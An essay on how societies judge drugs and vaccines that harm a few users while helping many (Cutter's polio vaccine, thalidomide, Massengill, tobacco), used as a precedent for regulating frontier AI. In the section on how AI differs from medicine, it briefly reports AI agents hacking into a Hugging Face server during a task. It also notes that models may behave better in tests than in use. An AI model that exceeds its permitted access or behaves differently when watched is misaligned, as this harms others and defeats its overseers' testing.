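# Hazardous but valuable drugs and vaccines as precedents for judging AI risk

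## How hazardous medicines are judged and why AI is compared with them

Some medicines seriously injure a small share of the people who take them and greatly help the rest. Vaccines have paralysed or killed a few recipients while protecting millions from disease, and at least one widely sold painkiller relieved arthritis but caused heart attacks in some patients. Over the past century, regulators, courts and legislatures have developed ways to decide whether a firm may sell such a product, to whom and with what warnings, and who compensates the people it injures. Since 2023, researchers, company executives and politicians have proposed governing the most capable AI systems in similar ways.

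Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel prize-winning computer scientist whose research helped to create modern AI, is among the best-known advocates of the comparison. A drug company has to do about a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator. Hinton said on a podcast in October 2026 that such a process "seems like the very least we should have for AI" (Entrepreneur, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). A month later he told the Guardian that the lesson of thalidomide, a 1950s sedative that caused severe birth defects, was that "releasing and then suing them isn't the right way to do it" (quoted in Tom's Guide, *'We would have been better off never developing it'*). However, *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) found that people had so far drawn the analogy mostly through "vague metaphors".

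### The limits of the tobacco and asbestos precedents

Critics who accuse a firm of knowingly imposing a risk on the public usually compare it to cigarette or asbestos makers. In December 1953, executives of several US cigarette companies met because they feared that scientific findings would lead the government to curb smoking. They chose to call for more evidence instead of fighting the findings directly, and "more research is needed" became the industry's standard reply, as the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch recounts in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. In 2006, US federal judge Gladys Kessler found that the main cigarette companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking. Similarly, Sumner Simpson, president of the asbestos manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote in 1935 that the less people said about asbestos, the better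 off the firms would be. Lawyers for sick workers obtained his letters in the 1970s.

Cigarettes offered little to weigh against lung cancer except customers' enjoyment and the companies' revenue. Asbestos was somewhat more useful because it resists fire and insulates well, but other materials could serve many of the same purposes, and the workers who inhaled the dust got little of the benefit. The moral judgment of both industries therefore rested mostly on their concealment of the dangers. Once documents showed what the companies knew, hardly anyone needed to ask whether the products' benefits justified the deaths they caused.

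AI developers claim much larger benefits than makers of medicines do. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks that AI could help to cure most cancers, prevent Alzheimer's disease and even double the human lifespan, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. He has spoken of fitting a century of medical progress into five or ten years. Nobody has tested these hopes as a clinical trial tests a vaccine. But if they are right, withholding AI would lead to deaths, as withholding an effective vaccine does. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told CBS News that a model able to help make a biological weapon would usually draw on the same capabilities to help make vaccines. Similarly, many drugs work only because the liver processes them, and that processing can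 damage the liver.

AI executives also admit far more about the dangers of their products than tobacco executives did. "Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power," Amodei wrote at the start of *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published in January 2026 (quoted by SiliconANGLE in *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI*). After Anthropic's stock market offering that autumn, Kennedy (2026) observed in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* that the new investors could not complain that its boss had failed to warn them. AlgorithmWatch treats this openness as a strategy in itself. The contrast with tobacco is incomplete, because Amodei's essay favoured limited rules until stronger evidence of concrete danger appeared. That position has something in common with the tobacco industry's old call for more research,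 although Amodei wanted some rules at once. By the autumn he, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all spoken of a need for some form of regulation (Financial Express, *‘Same as pharma’*).

### Weighing benefit against risk

Hinton told the Guardian that companies should prove that a model "does more good than harm before it is released". He was asking for a favourable risk-benefit balance, meaning that a product's expected good outweighs its expected harm for a stated group of people, compared with the available alternatives. This standard is easier to meet than safety in the everyday sense, which hardly any effective medicine achieves. A drug that poisons many patients can have a good balance as a treatment for a fatal cancer but would have a terrible one as a treatment for headaches.

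A product's residual risk is the harm that remains when a firm makes it properly and people use it as intended. This includes liver damage from a correctly made and correctly prescribed drug, but not injury from a contaminated batch, which better manufacturing would have prevented. The distinction matters when someone has to pay for an injury, because the maker cannot remove a residual risk by taking more care, only by making a different product or none.

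Reports of drug risks often give only the relative risk, which is how many times as likely a harm is with the product as without it. Weighing the harms against the benefits also requires the absolute risk, which is how many people in a given number suffer the harm. Suppose that one drug doubles the risk of a condition that otherwise strikes 1 person in 10,000, and another doubles the risk of a condition that otherwise strikes 1 in 100. The relative risk is 2 for both, but if a million people take each drug, the first causes about 100 extra cases and the second about 10,000.

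If each drug prevents 5 deaths in every 10,000 users and the side effect is fatal, the drug with the rare side effect kills 1 person per 10,000 users and saves a net 4 lives. The drug with the common side effect kills 100, a net loss of 95 lives. But an informed patient has no reason to choose even the first drug if another prevents the same 5 deaths and kills nobody.

### Liability and regulation

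A society can deal with such harms by compensating injured people afterwards or by controlling beforehand what firms may sell. The oldest route to compensation is a negligence claim, in which the injured person must show that the firm failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. California's legislature tried to apply this idea to AI with SB 1047, which would have let the state's attorney general sue a developer if a lack of "reasonable care" led to death, injury or certain other harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill (The Argument, *We need to be able to sue AI companies*).

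A firm can take every reasonable precaution and still hurt people, and negligence law does not make it pay for harm from this residual risk. Strict liability makes the firm pay for harm its product caused even if it was not careless. The usual justification is that the maker can spread the cost across all buyers through the price, while a single victim cannot. But applying the rule without limit to a useful medicine can make it too expensive to sell. An influential American restatement of the law of civil wrongs, published in 1965, therefore excused makers of "unavoidably unsafe" products from strict liability if they prepared the product properly and gave adequate warning. It used the rabies vaccine as its example.

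No-fault compensation schemes pay injured people from a fund without proof that anyone did wrong, although claimants normally still have to show that the product caused the injury or that the injury fits a category the scheme accepts. Claimants can be paid sooner, and the maker keeps selling the product. But evidence that a lawsuit would uncover may be lost, because courts can force a firm to hand over its internal letters and test results, while a fund that doesn't consider fault has little reason to look for them.

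In the United States, regulation of drugs before sale grew out of a mass poisoning in 1937. The Massengill company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison. The company had checked the taste, colour and labelling but not the toxicity of the ingredients, and at least 107 people died (Coca, Coca-Asensio and Esteban Bueno, 2022, *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*). The FDA could pursue Massengill only for labelling the product an elixir, which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. The next year Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which gave the FDA authority to demand evidence of safety before sale.

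Premarket approval bars a firm from selling a product until a regulator has reviewed required tests and approved the product. Carpenter and Ezell stress that the tests and the veto depend on each other. A firm tests more thoroughly than it would by choice because the regulator's threshold for launching a product is probably higher than its own, and the regulator can dictate how the firm conducts the tests because it can block the sale. Drug testing starts in animals, then moves to small human trials for basic toxicity, and then to trials of safety and efficacy in patients.

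Even good trials miss rare harms because they include too few people. If a drug injures 1 user in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 participants has a 1 − (0.9999)^3,000, or about 26 percent, chance of including at least one such injury. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 30,000 participants, and more if the injury also occurs in people who never took the drug. Regulators therefore rely on post-market surveillance, the search for harms after a product is in general use. They collect doctors' reports of suspected side effects, search medical databases and order further trials, and they can change the label or remove the drug from sale. This system is weaker in practice than on paper. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies.

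### Three questions about any harmful product

Judging a firm's conduct requires separate evidence on what it knew and when, what it told regulators, doctors and users, and whether people would have accepted the product if the firm had told them everything. The evidence on one question can favor the firm while the evidence on another counts against it.

Massengill did not know that its solvent, diethylene glycol, was deadly, because it had not checked. An honest account of what the company knew has to include what an ordinary test would have revealed. Massengill also did not tell buyers that the product contained diethylene glycol. No informed patient would have taken it, since sulfanilamide was available without the poison.

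In a less familiar and harder case from the same years, analysts at the drug company Winthrop confirmed on 24 December 1940 that phenobarbital, a sedative, had contaminated a batch of its antibacterial sulfathiazole. Coca and colleagues relate that Winthrop did not alert the FDA and recalled the batch inefficiently. Twelve weeks later the head of the FDA's Boston station learned that three girls had fallen into a coma after taking sulfathiazole. About 120,000 contaminated tablets were in circulation. William Weiss, the chairman of Sterling Products, told the agency he thought Winthrop had misjudged the seriousness of the problem and had not tried to hide it. Either way, the firm had kept quiet for weeks, but neither its silence nor the contamination counted against sulfathiazole itself, which remained a useful drug when Winthrop made it properly.

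Winthrop's conduct calls for a verdict on concealment, a finding that a firm did wrong by hiding or distorting what it knew about a risk. A verdict on the balance is a finding about whether people should have used the product if everything known about it had been disclosed. Cigarettes attract both verdicts, which makes the two easy to confuse. But a firm can be honest about a product that is still unacceptable, or lie about one that many informed people would still have wanted.

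Disputes over AI already involve both kinds of verdict. Florida accuses OpenAI of releasing its chatbot ChatGPT while knowing that it harmed users, and of marketing it as safe, including for children, according to The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. Internal documents could confirm or refute this allegation of concealment. Public warnings about human extinction are no defence, because a company that gave them could still have hidden what its staff knew about harm to teenagers. Even proof that a developer disclosed everything would not settle whether anyone should accept the risk.

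### How a frontier model differs from a medicine

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI train it using very large amounts of data and computing power. Training produces a set of numbers, the model's weights, which can be copied like any other computer file. Carpenter and Ezell list four typical features of these models: they serve many purposes, they cost a great deal to develop, people can use them for harmful as well as useful ends, and they create risks for society as a whole. A drug, by contrast, has a fixed composition and a short list of approved uses, which is one reason drug-style approval may fit AI badly.

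The person who takes a drug usually receives both its benefit and its side effects, whereas AI may harm people who never used it. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) covers lawsuits alleging that chatbots contributed to violence against others as well as to self-harm. Booth's *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton* (2026) reports Hinton's warning of a larger incident, such as a temporary blackout of financial or power systems. Medicine has some such cases, notably live vaccines whose weakened virus can spread from the recipient to others, but they are exceptions.

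Consent differs for the same reason. A patient can read the label, ask a doctor and refuse the drug, but a person who depends on the power grid can't refuse the AI systems that could disrupt it. When an interviewer asked Amodei in November 2025 who had elected him and Altman to make such decisions, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). Voters can consent for a whole country through legislation, which gives compulsory vaccination its legitimacy, but most people affected by a global technology live outside the country that writes the law.

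A regulator who finds that a drug is dangerous can order it off the shelves, and the remaining stock is finite. The recall can't undo the harm already done, but it prevents more. Nobody can recall an AI model this way once its weights have been stolen or published. A model can also be dangerous before its release. Carpenter and Ezell point out that few people would want to steal a failed drug, whereas an unreleased model may be worth stealing, and they ask whether regulators should have to approve the training of some models as well as their release. A system can also cause harm while its own developer is using it. Financial Express describes how AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, hacked into a Hugging Face server in 2026 while working on a task for OpenAI.

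The hardest difference to overcome may be that AI's risks are harder to measure than a drug's. Drug regulators mostly know which injuries to look for, and they can count them in thousands of comparable patients. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that AI may be worse than that, because nobody has thought of some of the possible events. Developers and governments rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, but testers mostly try what they can already imagine. Similarly, banks' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not allow for a large enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in tests than in use. The odds of catastrophe that AI researchers and developers quote are therefore personal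 judgments, unsupported by anything like a clinical trial. Carpenter and Ezell argue that anyone who reasons from the worst case must also consider how people would respond to it. They do not conclude that regulators should adopt the most restrictive rule whenever somebody can describe how AI might end the world.

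## The Cutter polio vaccine, 1955: liability without fault

In April 1955, Cutter Laboratories, a family-owned drug company in Berkeley, California, sold polio vaccine that contained live poliovirus. The vaccine gave polio to some of the children who received it, and the virus spread to their relatives and neighbours. A jury later found that Cutter had not been negligent but still ordered it to pay damages.

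### How live virus survived

The United States had 58,000 cases of polio in 1952, according to the magazine Distillations. Manufacturers made Jonas Salk's polio vaccine by growing three dangerous strains of poliovirus in monkey kidney cells and then killing the virus with formaldehyde. Killed virus can't multiply, but it still teaches the immune system to recognise live virus. TIME's *Cutter Verdict* explained in 1955 that too much formaldehyde or too long a treatment made the vaccine useless, while too little of either left live virus in it.

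Salk assumed that formaldehyde kills the virus at a steady rate. If each day of treatment killed 90 percent of the remaining virus, a fluid with a million live particles per litre would contain one per litre after six days and one per thousand litres after nine. No practical test could confirm the last figure. Manufacturers measured the early decline and trusted that it would continue.

The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) found that manufacturers had often detected live virus after the formaldehyde treatment should have inactivated all of it. Roos, writing for History.com, explains that proteins in the vaccine clumped together and shielded some of the virus from the formaldehyde. Filtering the fluid before treatment removes clumps and cell debris, but a coarse filter can let clumps through, and new ones can form if the filtered fluid stands for long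 before it is treated.

It is less clear how far Cutter was to blame. ASBMB's *Lessons from how the polio vaccine went from the lab* states that the company did not follow Salk's detailed protocol. But government investigators could not determine exactly why the virus had survived, and Surgeon General Leonard Scheele said they had found no evidence that Cutter deliberately cut corners. Other manufacturers had trouble with the same process. One lot from Wyeth Laboratories was also suspected after several vaccinated children and their contacts caught polio, although repeated tests found no virus in it.

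### Why the safety tests missed it

Manufacturers tested for live virus by injecting vaccine into monkeys and by adding it to cells in a laboratory dish. The Public Health Service considered the cell test more sensitive, but only if the sample was large enough.

Suppose a 100-litre lot of vaccine contains about 100 live virus particles, one per litre on average, scattered at random. A half-litre sample would contain 0.5 particles on average and would have about a 61 percent chance (e^(−0.5)) of containing none, so even a perfect test would pass this lot more often than not. At one cubic centimetre per injection, the lot would supply 100,000 doses, about 100 of them with live virus. The manufacturer would have to test about three litres to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the virus. Clumping makes detection harder because it gathers the same number of particles into fewer places.

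If a firm made ten such lots, the half-litre test would reject about four and pass about six, although all ten were equally dangerous. The rejected lots were therefore evidence that the passing lots might also be dangerous, but a regulator who saw only the passing lots would see no failures.

The 1954 field trial was less reassuring about Cutter's vaccine than it seemed. Only two firms, Parke Davis and Eli Lilly, supplied the trial vaccine, and the manufacturer, Salk's laboratory and a government laboratory each tested it. In 1955, the government released most lots of the commercial vaccine after reading the manufacturers' records. It completed its own cell tests on about half the lots and monkey tests on only six.

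### The recall and the toll

The government licensed six manufacturers on 12 April 1955, the day the favourable trial results came out. On 25 April the Public Health Service heard of a paralysed child in Chicago who had received Cutter's vaccine, and the next day of five more cases in California. On 27 April it asked Cutter to recall its vaccine, and the company notified all its distributors within an hour. On 7 May Scheele recommended suspending polio vaccination nationwide.

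Inspectors then visited the manufacturers' plants one by one. The government began to clear existing stocks again on 13 May, starting with Parke Davis, and issued stricter requirements later that month. Manufacturers had to take samples in a uniform way and test for virus at two critical points, one of them after filling the final containers. The government also planned to make its minimum requirements, previously only guides, mandatory. TIME reported that 6.5 million children had received the vaccine by late August, instead of the planned 20 million.

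Epidemiologists traced the cases back to particular lots. Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, in *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*, gave these provisional figures for polio linked to Cutter's vaccine:

| Group | Cases | Paralytic cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated people | 79 | 61 | 5 |
| Family contacts | 105 | 80 | 4 |
| Other community contacts | 20 | 17 | 2 |
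| Total | 204 | 158 | 11 |

In *The Cutter Incident*, Nathanson and Langmuir (1963) attributed more than 250 cases of polio to the Cutter vaccine. Fewer than half of the victims had received the vaccine themselves.

Far more people caught the virus than fell seriously ill. The publisher's summary of *The Cutter incident* (2007), a history by the vaccine scientist Paul Offit, reports that 200,000 people were injected with live virus, 70,000 became ill, 200 were permanently paralysed and 10 died. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* lists about 120,000 contaminated doses and 100,000 exposed household contacts, for a total of at least 220,000 people. Gavi's review of Offit's book, *The Cutter Incident by Paul Offit*, describes all 220,000 as injected children, probably because it merged the two groups. These totals are estimates, whereas doctors reported the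 204 cases individually.

Among the 309,000 children who received Cutter's vaccine in school clinics, the Public Health Service counted 35 polio cases where it would have expected 5. The relative risk was about 7, and the absolute increase was about 1 case per 10,000 children. The risk varied greatly between lots. Langmuir and colleagues linked two lots used in Idaho to 152 cases per 100,000 injections, including cases among contacts. Most of the other school lots had between 11 and 15 per 100,000, and two had none.

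### What Cutter and the government knew

The clearest early warning came from Bernice Eddy, a scientist at the federal Laboratory of Biologics Control. Between August and November 1954, she found that three of six Cutter samples paralysed monkeys, according to The Washington Post's *The tainted polio vaccine that sickened and fatally paralyzed children in 1955* (2020). She told William Workman, the head of the laboratory, who recommended licensing all six manufacturers, including Cutter, in April 1955. The detailed calendar of events that the Public Health Service published that summer omits Eddy's result.

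Her samples probably did not come from the lots that later paralysed children, because manufacturers began submitting commercial lots only in January 1955. But the result was a warning about Cutter's process, and it followed earlier signs of trouble. In March 1954, two of the first six experimental lots the laboratory tested had failed, and two more had failed their manufacturers' own tests. Officials delayed the field trial by four weeks to investigate.

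In June 1955 Scheele told American doctors that the government had no hint of difficulties because manufacturers had reported their good batches but not the bad ones they threw away (The Press' *Production of Vaccine* (1955)). The claim that it had no hint is hard to reconcile with Eddy's monkeys and the failures of 1954. The Public Health Service acknowledged that its rules required records only for lots that a firm wanted to release. Manufacturers therefore did not have to report the batches they discarded, although they could have volunteered the information.

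This evidence does not make a strong case that Cutter concealed the danger. The company told doctors that formaldehyde had inactivated the virus, which was false, but nothing in the official findings suggests that it knew this. The government's failure looks worse, because it licensed Cutter's vaccine after Eddy had given her superior a direct reason to doubt it.

Informed parents would not have chosen Cutter's contaminated lots while other firms were selling safer ones, but properly made vaccine had a much better balance of benefit and harm. Langmuir and colleagues reported preliminary figures from upstate New York for May to October 1955, in which paralytic polio struck 4.0 per 100,000 vaccinated children and 20.9 per 100,000 unvaccinated ones, a difference of about 17 cases per 100,000 in one season. Cutter's vaccine paralysed about 15 of every 100,000 people who received it, or nearly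 40 if paralysed contacts are included. The comparison is rough, because the New York children were not randomly assigned to the two groups, but it shows that the contamination could cancel a season's benefit. The balance therefore counted against Cutter's bad lots and not against Salk's vaccine, much as Winthrop's contaminated tablets had not discredited sulfathiazole.

### Gottsdanker v. Cutter Laboratories

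Anne Gottsdanker developed polio after receiving Cutter's vaccine in Santa Barbara, California. The disease permanently paralysed her right leg and weakened her left. Her family's case went to trial in Oakland in November 1957, together with that of James Phipps, whose left arm was severely disabled. The jury heard 27 days of technical testimony, according to TIME's *Cutter in Court*.

The jurors explained their decision in an unusual written statement. They found that Cutter "was not negligent either directly or by inference", which Offit attributes to the rush to produce the vaccine and the lack of clear standards (New York Academy of Sciences' *Are Lawyers the Problem with Flu Vaccines*). But they felt that the law of warranty left them no alternative to holding Cutter liable. An implied warranty is a promise that the law adds to a sale even if the seller never makes it. Here the promise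 was that the product was fit for its purpose, and a vaccine that causes polio breaks that promise no matter how carefully the firm made the vaccine. The jury awarded $139,000 to the two children and $8,300 to their parents.

Cutter appealed, but the California District Court of Appeal ruled against it in *Gottsdanker v. Cutter Laboratories* (1960). A warranty normally protected only a direct buyer, and Cutter's main argument was that the children had bought nothing from it, since doctors had obtained the vaccine from pharmacies. California, however, already made an exception for food. In a 1939 case, a woman had recovered damages from the maker of a sandwich that her husband had bought. The judges saw no reason to treat vaccines differently. People take both into their bodies, and the digestive system can reject some poisons that an injection delivers directly.

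Cutter also argued that holding manufacturers to such a strict standard would slow the development of new medicines. The court replied that this might matter if patients were suing because a vaccine had failed to protect them, but it mattered little when the vaccine had caused the disease it was meant to prevent. The court added that if vaccines deserved an exemption, the legislature should create it. Because the court upheld the awards on this basis, it did not consider the families' argument that Cutter had been negligent after all.

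In 1969 the California Court of Appeal noted that strict liability had since replaced the warranty theory for such injuries. Injured people no longer had to argue that the seller had broken a promise made in the sale.

### Should a careful manufacturer pay?

One argument for making Cutter pay is that if the jury had considered only negligence, the two children would have received nothing from the company, although they had done nothing wrong and could not have discovered the danger. The public wanted children vaccinated partly to protect everyone else, so it would have been unfair to leave the cost of an accident with the children it injured. Strict liability also gives a manufacturer a reason to test beyond the official minimum, which would have been valuable in 1955 because the official tests were weak. The same problem would arise if an AI developer complied with inadequate rules.

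But a single firm may struggle to spread such costs through its prices. If all 158 people in the early count of paralytic cases had won $69,500, the average award to the two children, Cutter would have owed about $11 million. That is about $27 for each of the roughly 400,000 people who received its vaccine. Spread across the 5.4 million people who received any firm's vaccine that spring, the same bill would have been about $2 each. Insurance or a common fund can therefore make compensation affordable when one company could not cover it by raising its prices.

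Offit objects that the verdict drove companies out of the vaccine business. In *Legacy of an ill-fated vaccine* (2006), he counts 26 companies making five vaccines in 1957, 17 making eight in 1980 and four large ones making twelve in 2004. With so few manufacturers, a problem at one plant can leave a country short. In 2004 Chiron had to withdraw its entire supply of 48 million doses of influenza vaccine before the season began. Offit also thinks that a mistake about causation does more damage when courts don't require proof of fault. PharmTech's *Companies, Courts, and Cutter Case* develops this point with examples such as Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug that juries wrongly blamed for birth defects. In Cutter's case, however, the evidence of causation was strong. Investigators isolated live virus from three of its lots, and most of the paralysed vaccine recipients first lost movement in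 the injected limb.

The timing does not fit Offit's account well. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's journal, also gives a figure of 26 manufacturers for 1967, ten years after the trial began. *A Proposal for a Federal AIDS Immunization Policy* (Polizzi, 1994) reports that more than half of American vaccine makers left the business between 1968 and 1977, after a new series of large awards for childhood vaccine injuries. Gottsdanker may have made those later suits easier to win, but it did not drive the manufacturers out by itself. Offit acknowledges that mergers explain part of the decline, and he also blames the low value society places on prevention. Polizzi found that more than ten American companies were working on AIDS vaccines despite complaining about liability.

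The objection also does not apply equally to every injury. The 1965 restatement's exception for unavoidably unsafe products could protect the maker of a correctly produced vaccine with a rare side effect, but hardly one whose killed vaccine contained live virus. Offit still wanted injured children to receive help. He proposed extending the federal compensation programme that Congress had created in 1986 to all vaccines, and keeping injury claims out of the state courts.

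## Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

Thalidomide injured children even when the manufacturer made it correctly and their mothers took it as directed, whereas Cutter's vaccine paralysed children because live virus had survived manufacturing. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal launched thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957 and withdrew it in November 1961, after it had caused severe deformities in thousands of babies. American regulators did not approve it for sale in those years, but the disaster led Congress to pass a much stricter drug law in 1962.

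### A sedative sold as harmless

Most sleeping pills of the 1950s were barbiturates, which are addictive and can kill in overdose. Laboratory animals survived very large doses of thalidomide, and Grünenthal extrapolated these results to people, according to *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil*. In 1956 the company printed leaflets that recommended the drug for anxiety, stomach disorders and tuberculosis, and endorsed its use by pregnant women. Thalidomide went on sale in 46 countries. Doctors received free sample packets to give to patients with morning sickness, and until the drug was withdrawn, the advertising called it completely safe (*Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*).

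The claim that an overdose was unlikely to kill was largely true. But researchers can learn little from the dose that kills an animal about what smaller doses do to a person's nerves over several months, or to a fetus. An FDA pharmacologist also noticed that animals absorbed thalidomide poorly when they swallowed it, which could have made it look safer than it was.

### Nerve damage

Some people who took thalidomide for months developed peripheral neuritis, damage to the nerves of the hands and feet that causes tingling and pain. In October 1959 Ralf Voss, a neurologist in Düsseldorf, asked Grünenthal whether the drug could be responsible, and the company replied that it knew of no such effect. In December 1960 a British doctor, Leslie Florence, described similar cases in the British Medical Journal. His patients had taken the drug for eight months to two years, and Coca and colleagues report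 that the patients' symptoms subsided after they stopped taking it. Other patients suffered severe and possibly permanent damage.

Grünenthal did not keep the problem entirely secret. European labels probably mentioned it by the autumn of 1960, but the warning did little good while the advertising contradicted it. The problem was the main reason West Germany stopped sales without a prescription in 1961.

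### Birth defects

Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* recounts that a Grünenthal employee gave his pregnant wife samples of thalidomide, and their daughter was born without ears on Christmas Day 1956, before the drug's launch. A single birth could not show that thalidomide was the cause. The company's greater failure was to recommend the drug in pregnancy without studying its effects on the fetus.

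An ordinary animal test might have missed thalidomide's danger, whereas Massengill's solvent would have failed a simple toxicity test. Routine tests on rodents found thalidomide non-toxic (*Long-term follow-up of thalidomide embryopathy*), and scientists did not reproduce the limb defects in rabbits until 1962. Before telling doctors that pregnant women could use the drug, Grünenthal could still have followed the pregnancies of women who took it.

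William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, published a warning in The Lancet in December 1961, based on the observations of a midwife, Pat Sparrow. He reported multiple severe abnormalities in almost 20 percent of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide during pregnancy, whereas about 1.5 percent of all babies had a congenital abnormality. McBride had seen only a small number of births, but if those figures were typical, thalidomide harmed about 18 more babies in every 100 exposed to the drug. That is more than a thousand times the rate at which Cutter's vaccine paralysed its recipients.

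Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, reached the same conclusion independently. He telephoned Grünenthal on 15 November 1961 and discussed the drug at a medical conference three days later. The company refused to withdraw it and offered only to add a warning for pregnant women. On 26 November the newspaper Welt am Sonntag published the story, and Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide from the German market the next day. In January 1962 Lenz described 52 affected children in The Lancet.

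Misleading information from Grünenthal may have delayed the discovery that thalidomide caused birth deformities. A German researcher, H. Weicker, wrote to several American medical centres to ask whether they had seen more of these deformities. Only one, in Cincinnati, reported cases. Weicker suspected thalidomide but believed it was on sale throughout the United States, which should have led to many more cases there. Kelsey, the FDA's medical reviewer, later said that the agency held a letter from Grünenthal that gave this false impression.

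Thalidomide is estimated to have harmed more than 10,000 children, and it also caused an unknown number of miscarriages and stillbirths. Many survivors had shortened or missing arms and legs, and others had damaged ears, eyes or internal organs. Coca and colleagues cite an estimate of 1,500 to 3,000 affected newborns in Spain, where the authorities denied for more than 30 years that the drug had been sold.

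German prosecutors charged several Grünenthal executives, whose trial opened near Aachen in 1968. In 1970 the company agreed to pay 100 million marks to the affected children, whose families gave up further claims in return. The court ended the trial that December without a verdict, on the grounds that any guilt was minor and that continuing would serve no public interest.

### Frances Kelsey's objections

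The William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill, in the United States in September 1960. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had joined the agency the month before. Kelsey later told an FDA interviewer that her supervisors had thought a sleeping pill would be an easy case for a newcomer.

Under the law, Merrell could sell the drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Kelsey and two colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, each found deficiencies in the application. About 30 doctors had supplied reports on patients, but most of these reports were testimonials rather than scientific studies. Kelsey's husband, also a pharmacologist, noted "the very unusual claim" that thalidomide had no lethal dose, which could not be said of any other substance (UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist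 saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*). The FDA told Merrell that the application was incomplete, and did so again when the company resubmitted it.

Early in 1961 Kelsey read Florence's letter about nerve damage. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, had read it at about the same time but had not mentioned it in their telephone calls. He investigated in Europe and reported that the damage was not particularly serious and might be due to poor diet. On 25 May Kelsey wrote to him that Merrell had apparently known about the nerve damage but had not forthrightly disclosed it in the application. The FDA later investigated whether Merrell had been negligent in this matter but, as Kelsey recalled, could not establish that it had.

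The nerve damage also led Kelsey to ask about pregnancy. If a few months of thalidomide could harm an adult, up to nine months might harm a fetus, whose immature enzymes and kidneys handle drugs less well. Doctors had recently learned that the antibiotic chloramphenicol was unusually toxic to small babies for a similar reason. Merrell had studied thalidomide only in late pregnancy. At a conference in September 1961, it brought in its clinical investigators to persuade the FDA, but they stopped criticising the agency when someone asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy and they realised there were no data. Kelsey repeated the concern in a memo of 26 September, when Merrell was pressing for approval in time for the Christmas season (KevinMD's *How one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster* (2019)).

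Kelsey held up the drug because Merrell could not show that it was safe, and the law put the burden of proof on the company. She had not predicted missing arms or legs, and the news from Germany surprised her.

### Merrell's "investigational" tablets

The 1938 law stopped Merrell from selling thalidomide but hardly restricted its distribution for experiments. The company supplied the drug to more than 1,000 doctors but gave the FDA the names of only 30 or 40. Its sales staff told doctors that approval was close, and many doctors were told that they did not need to worry much about keeping records. Many patients did not know they were taking an experimental drug.

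After Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide, Merrell wrote on 5 December 1961 to the investigators it had named to the FDA. It contacted the others only in February or March 1962. The FDA learned how many doctors had received the drug when it obtained the complete list that April. Its inspectors then began visiting the doctors to collect the remaining tablets and ask about pregnant patients.

The agency eventually linked about 17 affected births in the United States to thalidomide, the figure WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) also gives. In ten cases the tablets came from Merrell's trials, and in the others the mother had obtained the drug abroad. Kelsey did not claim the count was complete, since records were poor and investigators could not identify early miscarriages. Coca and colleagues are wrong to write that thalidomide affected nobody in the United States.

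### Concealment and the balance

The case that Grünenthal concealed harm is strongest for nerve damage, because the company had reports of it and played them down. Grünenthal probably did not know before 1961 that thalidomide deformed babies, but it did know that it had not studied the question. Even so, it "deliberately" left the impression that pregnant women could use the drug safely, according to *Life situation of women impaired by Thalidomide embryopathy in North Rhine-Westphalia*. The company therefore misrepresented how much it knew, even if it was not hiding a known danger.

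The risks also plainly outweighed the benefits for pregnant women. Better sleep or relief from nausea could not justify a substantial risk of severe deformity, and an informed woman could have done without the drug. The warning Merrell was willing to print would have helped some women but not all, because the damage happens in the first three months, often before a woman knows she is pregnant.

The balance between benefit and risk was closer for other adults. Kelsey thought there was "a grain of truth" in Merrell's argument that thalidomide would save some people who overdosed on sleeping pills, but she did not think this outweighed the known and unknown dangers. The benefit can be much greater for some serious diseases, and the FDA approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy in 1998.

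### What the 1962 law changed

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly because he thought that companies charged high prices for new drugs of doubtful value. His proposals made little progress until The Washington Post reported Kelsey's story in July 1962. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments unanimously that October. The amendments and the regulations that followed in 1963 made four main changes:

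1. **Approval became an active decision.** A company could no longer sell a drug because the FDA had failed to object in time. The new law gave the agency 180 days to act, as *Certified Safe* (2024) notes, but the drug stayed off the market until the FDA said yes.
2. **Companies had to prove that a drug worked.** They needed "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which the law defined as evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts. Testimonials like those in Merrell's application would not be enough.
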